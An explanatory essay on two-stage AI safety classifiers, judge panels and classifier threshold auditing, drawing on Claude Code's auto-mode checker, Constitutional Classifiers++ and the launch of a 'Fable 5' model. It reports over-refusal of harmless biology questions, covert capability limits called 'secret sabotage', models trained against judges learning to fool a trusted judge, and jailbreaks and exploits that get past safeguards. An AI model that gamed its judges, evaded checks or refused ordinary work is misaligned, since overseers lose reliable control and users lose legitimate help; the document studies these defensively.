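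In a safety classifier arranged this way, the system blocks a request only if both stages flag it. If the stages' errors are independent, and FRR is the false rejection rate:

combined FAR = 1 − (1 − FAR₁) × (1 − FAR₂)

combined FRR = FRR₁ × FRR₂

Suppose the first stage misses 2% of harmful requests and flags 10% of harmless ones, while the second misses 5% and flags 1%. Together they miss 6.9% of harmful requests but block only 0.1% of harmless ones. The second stage runs on only about a tenth of harmless traffic.

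The opposite arrangement blocks a request if either stage flags it. The stages then miss 0.1% of harmful requests but block 10.9% of harmless ones. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) call this the OR rule and the earlier arrangement the AND rule in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence*. Neither is better in general, because each reduces one type of error but increases the other.

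Real errors are rarely independent, since an item that confuses one checker often confuses another. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a sheep disease, gives formulas that allow for this. If the stages flag shares a and b of some kind of request, and their verdicts on that kind have a correlation of r, the share that both flag is:

a × b + r × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

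| Correlation | Block if both flag: FAR | Block if both flag: FRR | Block if either flags: FAR | Block if either flags: FRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10.9% |
| 0.1 | 6.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 10.6% |
| 0.3 | 6.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% |

A correlation of 0.3 makes the smaller error about ten times as common in both arrangements and barely reduces the larger one. When both stages must flag a request, the first stage also flags almost every harmless request that the second would block. The second stage then blocks about 10% of the harmless requests it receives, although it would block only 1% of all harmless requests. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* makes the general point that a second test's accuracy depends on the first result when the tests are not independent. A developer should therefore measure the second stage on items the first stage has escalated.

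WHO has a similar concern about HIV tests and advises checking that two tests don't react to the same harmless substances. WHO (2023) also warns that two positive results in a row are much less reliable when fewer than 5% of tests are positive, and says that a third test solves the problem.

Claude Code's automatic check uses two stages, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for each. The first stage answers yes or no immediately, under instructions to block when in doubt. If the first stage flags an action, the same model reasons about it before giving a final verdict.

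| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed (52 real actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false rejections but let through about 10 more of every 100 dangerous actions. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, adding the second stage reduces the total harm from both kinds of error as long as missing a dangerous action is less than about 780 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. After a block, the agent usually needs only one retry, because it looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the system hands the decision to the user. The 17% is a rough estimate, because with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

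### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic also uses two stages to stop its Claude models from revealing how to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the version that they built to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5:

1. A probe reads the model's internal activations as the model writes. This costs almost nothing, because the model has to compute the activations anyway.
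2. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier examines the request and the response together. Cunningham and colleagues made this classifier by further training Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model.
3. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's, both in log-odds. The system refuses if the final score is too high.

The first stage can have a high false-alarm rate because a false alarm only triggers a run of the second classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares escalation to referring a customer to a manager instead of turning the customer away. Over a month of real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system refused 0.05%, so fewer than one in 100 escalated exchanges ended in a refusal.

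The original Constitutional Classifiers had a refusal rate of 0.38% on real traffic. However, two-stage checking doesn't explain most of the improvement, as a comparison of four systems shows:

| System | Relative computing cost | Refusals on real traffic | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous design, rebuilt for comparison | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
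| First two-stage version | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Final version with the probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The rebuilt version of the previous design already refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the single classifier refused less than the final system did. The two stages mainly reduced the computing power needed to run a good classifier. The final version needs about a fortieth of the computing power of the single classifier and an eighth of that of the first two-stage version. Newer models and other engineering improvements also contributed to these savings. Updating the second classifier in the first two-stage version would by itself have cut that version's computing needs to a third.

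Adding the two scores keeps the probe's evidence, which the system would lose if the second stage overruled the first. In tests on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, combining the probe with the classifier stopped more attacks than combining two separate classifiers, even though the probe uses far less compute. The probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights on the same data they used for the comparison, which somewhat favors every combination, but equal weights did almost as well.

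Anthropic recruited red-teamers to try to defeat the final system, and they spent about 1,736 hours on 198,000 attempts. They were looking for one method that would get detailed answers to all eight questions in a set about such weapons. An answer counted if a language-model grader gave it at least half the score of an unprotected model's answer. The red-teamers found one method that worked on more than five questions, and none that worked on all eight.

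This is good evidence that the system is hard to defeat, but weaker evidence that it is harder to defeat than earlier ones. At the rate for the rebuilt previous design, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, but if attempts were independent, there would still be a 12% chance of finding one or none. Results also depend on who attacks the system. In the bounty program for the first two-stage version, nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions, but experts outside the program did, using automated tools and substantial effort.

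### Why asking again may not help

A cheaper way to get a second opinion is to ask the same judge again, or to take a majority vote of several similar judges. With many candidates, this backfires if voting multiplies the FAR by more than the TAR, a condition given in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*. Voting makes the more likely verdict on each answer even more likely. Suppose 60% of wrong answers fool a judge three times in four, and the other 40% fool it one time in 20. A single vote approves 47% of wrong answers, while a majority of very many votes approves 60%. If 90% of right answers always pass and the rest never do, voting doesn't change the TAR. If 40% of all answers are right, precision then falls from 56% to 50%.

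Voting can still help when it raises the FAR. If every right answer instead passes each vote with a 60% chance, voting raises the TAR from 60% to 100% and precision from 46% to 53%.

Real judges show both patterns. On MATH-500, where many wrong answers fool most of the judges, going from one vote to nine lowered the best achievable precision on 61% of the problems. On GPQA, the same change raised it on 86% of the questions. A developer can use a small labeled test to find out which pattern applies before paying for nine calls per answer.

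Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel of judges provides. Nine models from seven families answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Any two judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

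effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation)

For nine judges, this gives 2.2. Adding judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. The best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two other sets of questions. More complex ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

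Agreement among judges is therefore a poor reason to skip a review. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges who all agreed would almost never have been wrong. If approval requires a probability of 0.98, as in the earlier example, even a unanimous panel would have to defer. Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree, so judges may do better on questions with clear answers. But a test in which judges chose the better of two responses also gave about two effective votes.

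A useful second check relies on different evidence from the first. A probe can complement a text classifier, and unit tests can complement a language-model judge. More reasoning by the same model helps only if it corrects the original mistake. In most of the missed dangerous actions that Anthropic examined, Claude Code's checker detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Running the checker again would probably produce the same error.

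### Training against both stages

The safer arrangement of the two checks changes when an attacker or a model in training is optimizing against them. If a system escalates only what the first stage flags, it approves everything else immediately, so the optimizer only has to fool the first stage. A training reward should require approval from both checks. The check that uses less compute can still run first, with the more accurate one examining only what the first approves.

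Even then, the product of the two error rates is a poor guide to the risk. Suppose each check wrongly approves 1% of bad outputs, independently, so that 0.01% pass both. If another 1 in 100,000 bad outputs reliably passes both checks, the combined FAR rises only to 0.011%, but a model that finds this exploit can earn the full reward every time.

Gupta and Joshi found no tests of combined judges in reinforcement learning, so the evidence comes from related experiments. In one, researchers trained models against judges that reason before giving a verdict, then measured the results with a separate, trusted judge. The models learned to fool the trusted judge too, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing test. A more accurate second stage offers little protection if it shares the first stage's weaknesses.

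Combining different kinds of checks has worked better. One team rewarded a model for matching its own majority answer only if that answer also passed a formal proof check. Across nine benchmarks, models trained this way did about as well as models trained on the correct answers (35.40 versus 35.56 in one case). Another team used a process reward model only on prompts where every answer had failed the main check. This avoided the exploits that appeared when the process reward model supplied the whole reward.

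If running the accurate check on every approval takes too many resources, the system can run it on a random share. An exploit that passes only the first check is then rewarded only part of the time. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, models did not learn to exploit a keyword that worked half the time, but it is unclear whether checking half of approvals would be enough in other settings.

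Developers can also improve a check after attackers have found its weaknesses. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks on Claude Code's automatic check and kept another set secret. After Anthropic strengthened the check, the new version caught about half of the secret attacks that the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The secret attacks were not adapted to the stronger check, so measuring its resistance to an optimizer would require a new search for weaknesses.

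## Auditing and adjusting the threshold in service

Anthropic deliberately set a very strict threshold for its Fable 5 model and later loosened it. At launch on June 9, 2026, the model's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). If a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next-most-capable model, answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback and reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

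The classifiers also block some requests that Anthropic considers probably harmless, a group it calls the safety margin. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a request must look very clearly safe to pass, and the margin was much larger than in any earlier launch. For cybersecurity, Anthropic distinguishes prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk uses such as penetration testing, low-risk uses such as scanning public systems, and benign uses such as debugging. The classifiers are meant to block all prohibited and high-risk requests, and the safety margin adds a large fraction of the low-risk requests and some benign ones.

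A high cost ratio can justify a wide margin by itself, but Anthropic also favors one because many jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) are narrow. With a wide margin, they often unlock only requests that were probably harmless anyway. This resembles raising a threshold because attackers can inflate their scores by a limited amount.

The launch classifier blocked almost everything in biology. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon abilities they could not get elsewhere. It also noted that harmful and useful work can look alike, since making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

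Users complained immediately. Silicon Canals reported that the model could not explain what a prion is without handing the question to the weaker model. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". A commentator in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* found the filters frustrating but thought Anthropic was within its rights. The August retraining, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, began with a rewrite of the rules that define allowed content.

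Anthropic has changed the safeguards again since then. With Fable 5.1, in September, the company began to allow searches for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* predicts about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code. Anthropic also chose a wider safety margin for that model because it was better at cyberattacks. Interventions could still fall because the company had also changed which requests it wanted to block. Fable 5.2, released in November, keeps strong safeguards in both fields. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organizations doing beneficial work in these fields can apply to use Mythos, the same underlying model, through verification programs that the company recently expanded.

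### The cost ratio behind the launch setting

The ratio implied by the launch setting depends on how likely the blocked requests were to be harmful, which Anthropic has not published. If a high-school biology question had a one-in-100,000 chance of helping someone do harm, blocking it would make sense only if a false approval were at least about 100,000 times as bad as a false rejection.

That sounds extreme, but a fallback is a softer rejection than a refusal, and it changes what both costs measure. A harmless user loses only the difference between the two models' answers. An attacker still gets whatever the weaker model is willing to provide, so blocking prevents only the extra harm that Fable could do:

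R = (harm if Fable answers − harm if Opus answers) / (value of Fable's answer − value of Opus's answer)

R's numerator refers to a harmful request and its denominator to a harmless one. For a homework question, the denominator is close to zero, which makes R very large. The denominator is much larger for a long research project, because Anthropic considers even Opus 5, the newer fallback model for biology, less capable than Fable 5 at such work. Replacing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 narrowed the gap with Fable 5 for both attackers and harmless users. The numerator and denominator therefore both shrank, and R could have risen or fallen.

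The same flag can also do more harm in one product than in another. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that fallback is automatic in the company's apps, but developers who use the API have to set it up themselves. Until they do, a flagged request gets no answer. If an outright refusal is 100 times as bad for a harmless user as a fallback, then a wrong approval that is 100,000 times as bad as a wrong flag in the apps is only 1,000 times as bad in the API. The apps and the API therefore need different thresholds.

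The launch setting may also reflect the value of an early release, which the ratio leaves out because it isn't part of the harm from any single error. By blocking biology, Anthropic could release the model to everyone else weeks earlier, and that could justify accepting a crude classifier for a while.

### A session rate and a topic rate

Suppose 4% of sessions include a biology question, and the classifier blocks every such question. The company can truthfully report that its safeguards trigger in only 4% of sessions, even though people who ask about biology never get an answer.

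Tests from before the August revision found equally uneven blocking. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small experiment on a personal website, used 120 multiple-choice exam questions. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) used eight larger sets of medical questions. The table shows selected results, with the first three rows from the website experiment and the rest from Okonkwo and colleagues.

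| Questions | Number | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| High-school math, philosophy and econometrics | 45 | 0% |
| High-school biology | 15 | 100% |
| Virology | 15 | 73% |
| Medical licensing exam (MedQA) | 1,273 | 17.4% |
| Biomedical research papers (PubMedQA) | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| Rare disease diagnosis (RareBench) | 1,122 | 99.4% |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions in the small experiment and refused at most 0.4% in the three larger sets shown here, so the blocking was specific to Fable 5. The figures imply that Fable 5 refused about 30% of the basic-science questions in MedQA and 3% of the clinical ones. These rates don't conflict with the reported session rate, because few sessions consist of medical exam questions, although Okonkwo and colleagues found the two hard to reconcile.

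A useful test of over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) includes harmless questions at several distances from the sensitive topic, some requests that the classifier should block, and another model for comparison. The small experiment had all of these but only 15 questions per subject. The classifier blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, so its true block rate for that subject was probably above 80%. It blocked four fewer virology questions, but a gap that small could be chance, so the experiment doesn't show that the classifier was stricter on high-school biology.

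The test also has to record which model answered. Okonkwo and colleagues concluded that refused questions did not go to Opus, but they used the API, where fallback is off by default. In Anthropic's apps, an evaluator could miss a fallback that did happen. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code recorded the switch to Opus in a separate log entry, so an evaluator who read only the answers could credit Fable with Opus's work and count no refusals.

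### What fewer fallbacks leave unknown

Anthropic has described the 85% reduction in two ways. In August, it said the figure covered all biology-related fallbacks, so the reduction could include harmful requests that now get through. In September, it said the figure covered harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine, which makes it a measure of false rejections alone. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but neither the 85% figure nor the announcement gives a false approval rate.

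Whether the change reduced total harm depends on the FAR. Suppose the launch classifier blocked every biology request and the new one approves 85% of the harmless ones. The new setting is better as long as:

FAR < 0.85 × (harmless requests per harmful one) / R

| Cost ratio | 1 in 1,000 requests harmful | 1 in 10,000 harmful | 1 in 100,000 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8.5% | 85% | any FAR |
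| 100,000 | 0.85% | 8.5% | 85% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.085% | 0.85% | 8.5% |

Outsiders know neither the cost ratio nor the share of harmful requests, so they can't tell which cell applies. The revision is very likely an improvement if the true figures fall near the top right, but it would need strong evidence to justify it if they fall near the bottom left.

### Items whose outcome nobody sees

A bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. Medicine has a version called verification bias, because doctors usually send patients for a definitive test such as a biopsy only after a first test comes back positive.

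The distortion can be large. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are sick, and a test flags 70 of them along with 90 healthy people. Doctors biopsy all 160 flagged patients but only 10% of the other 840, and find 3 of the 30 sick people the test missed. Among biopsied patients, the test seems to catch 70 of 73 sick people, or 96%, when it really catches 70%. It also seems to clear only 47% of healthy people, when it really clears 90%. Counting each unflagged biopsied patient ten times corrects both figures if the doctors chose those patients at random.

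Refusals by the checker itself can cause the same distortion. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested language models as screeners on 844 cases involving toxins or harmless sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to engage with 83% of the toxins and 38% of the harmless sequences. The error rates therefore depend heavily on whether refusals count as rejections or drop out of the calculation:

| | FAR, answered cases only | False rejection rate, answered cases only | FAR, all cases | False rejection rate, all cases |
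|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97.6% | 0% | 16.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71.9% | 1.5% | 17.0% | 8.0% |

Using all cases is right if the system blocks sequences that the screener refuses to judge. If the system lets them through, the true FAR is even higher than the figure for answered cases.

Auditors of language-model systems have an advantage over banks, because the rejected text still exists and a reviewer can read it. For a blocked request, the developer can also have the model write the answer offline for the reviewer alone. Nobody can recover the sender's intention, so reviewers have to judge whether the answer would add to the danger if the sender meant harm.

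The text needed for an audit may not be kept for long. Anthropic originally required all Fable 5 traffic to be kept for 30 days, partly to find false positives, so auditors had to draw their samples within that time. It has since offered eligible business customers zero retention, and it plans to let them store the data themselves and, by default, do any human review. An audit of Anthropic's remaining data could miss errors that mainly affect those customers.

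### A small audit

The auditor needs a random sample of rejections and a separate sample of approvals. Almost all approvals are of ordinary harmless requests, so the approval sample should include extra items on dangerous topics and extra items with very high approval scores, to catch exploits.

Suppose a safety classifier handles 100,000 requests in a week and reviewers have time for 1,000:

| Group | Requests | Reviewed | Harmful among reviewed | Estimated harmful | Estimated harmless |
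|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 2,000 | 400 | 80 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Approved, dangerous topics | 8,000 | 400 | 4 | 80 | 7,920 |
| Approved, highest scores on other topics | 10,000 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Approved, everything else | 80,000 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 80,000 |

Each reviewed rejection has a weight of 5, and each reviewed approval on a dangerous topic has a weight of 20. The estimated FAR is 80/480, or 17%, and the false rejection rate is 1,600/99,520, or 1.6%.

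The false rejection rate is fairly precise, with a 95% range of about 1.5% to 1.7%. The FAR is much less certain, since the four harmful approvals alone are compatible with a rate from 5% to 34%. In the largest group, 100 reviews found nothing harmful, but the group could still contain almost 2,400 harmful requests, which would put the FAR at 86%. By the arithmetic for rare errors, ruling out more than 80 harmful requests in that group would take about 3,000 reviews that find nothing harmful. It would take less work to send the classifier known attacks of many kinds and measure how often each kind passes, or to let a different type of detector choose which ordinary-looking approvals to review.

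Whether to move the threshold depends on the items close to it, not on these averages. If a false approval is 20 times as bad as a false rejection, the classifier should approve any request with less than a 4.8% chance of being harmful. In the example, 20% of all rejected requests are harmful, but the share may be much lower among those near the threshold. Suppose reviewers read 100 requests that were only narrowly rejected and find one harmful. The upper limit on the harmful share is then 4.7% at 95% confidence, which is low enough for approval, so the developer should loosen the threshold enough to approve requests in that range.

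### How people respond to false alarms

Reviewers get worse when almost everything they see is harmless. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands and did worst late in their sessions. An auditor reading hundreds of approved requests is in much the same position.

Mixing in requests already known to be harmful keeps reviewers alert and lets the developer measure how many they miss. The developer should disguise some of these, because the harmful requests that got past the classifier are likely to be subtle. Suppose reviewers in the example catch every harmful request among the rejections but only half of those among the approvals. The classifier then approved about 160 harmful requests rather than the estimated 80. The true FAR is 160/560, or 29%, which is higher than the audit's 17%. If reviewers miss the same share in both groups, the errors cancel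 out and the 17% is correct. Reviewers also shouldn't see the classifier's verdict, because they may go along with it.

The evidence on how false alarms affect users is mostly anecdotal. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the over-blocking had become a running joke and that some sessions stopped mid-task. Such reports show that users noticed the false alarms, but not how many gave up or went elsewhere.

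If harmless users do leave, the audit figures can mislead. Suppose a classifier receives 10,000 harmless biology requests and 10 harmful ones a week. If people stop sending half of the harmless requests, false rejections also halve, though the classifier is no better. The harmful share of requests doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, which seems to justify a stricter threshold. A developer should therefore track how many people ask about a topic, as well as how many requests the classifier blocks.

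Other users reword their requests and try again. Okonkwo and colleagues did this for the 1,115 RareBench questions that Fable 5 had refused, replacing a prompt about clinical decision support with a neutral one. Fable 5 then answered only 104 (9.3%). It might have answered some of those on a second try with the original wording, since the researchers asked each version only once. Honest rewording thus helped little, while a determined attacker can keep experimenting. To disrupt coordinated attacks, Anthropic now charges for biology requests that its classifier blocks before the model responds. This makes each blocked attempt more expensive for attackers and harmless users alike.

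Complaints help find false rejections, and Anthropic uses them to narrow its safeguards. But they are a one-sided guide to the threshold, because someone who got a harmful answer has no reason to report it. Users also can't report a false rejection that looks like an ordinary weak answer, because they don't know a safeguard intervened. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the company reversed hidden limits on the model after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Anthropic now lists some AI development tasks among those that trigger a visible fallback.

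### Moving the threshold or retraining

Full audits are slow, so developers need signals that can prompt one between scheduled dates. Regularly scoring a fixed set of old examples helps. If live scores change while scores on the fixed set stay the same, the traffic has changed rather than the classifier.

| Signal | What to check | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Live scores shift, but scores on the fixed set don't | Whether familiar kinds of request have become more or less common, or new kinds have appeared | Recalculate the threshold for a new mix of familiar kinds; collect labels for new kinds |
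| Scores on the fixed set shift | Recent changes to the classifier, its settings or its input format | Undo the change or recalibrate |
| Scores rise while an independent measure of quality stays flat or falls | The highest-scoring outputs | Stop training against the score and fix the exploit |
| The cost of an error changes | The cost drivers, such as the model's abilities, later checks and users' alternatives | Move the threshold |
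| A new model generates the outputs | Error rates on a labeled sample of its outputs | Set a new threshold before release |

Fable 5.1 is an example of changed costs, because each false approval does more harm when the model is better at cyberattacks. Anthropic's verification programs change the base rate instead. If one in 100,000 requests from vetted biologists is harmful, compared with one in 1,000 from the public, the same cost ratio justifies approving the biologists' requests at about one-hundredth of the likelihood ratio required for the public.

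Moving the threshold can't help much when harmless and harmful requests get similar scores. At launch, Fable 5's classifier blocked all 15 high-school biology questions and 11 of the 15 virology questions. A threshold loose enough to pass the biology questions would probably also have passed many of the virology ones. Retraining with clearer rules was therefore the better response, and Anthropic chose it. To test for this problem, a developer can calculate the total cost at every possible threshold on the audited sample. If even the lowest total is barely below the cost of rejecting everything, the classifier itself needs to be improved.

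Developers also usually respond to a specific exploit by retraining the classifier. In June, Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, but it still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, so the developer has to measure both error rates again after such a repair.

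A developer can change a threshold in minutes, but Anthropic spent several weeks on the biology revision. When a false approval could do serious harm, it makes sense to tighten the threshold first and recalculate it once a better classifier is ready.
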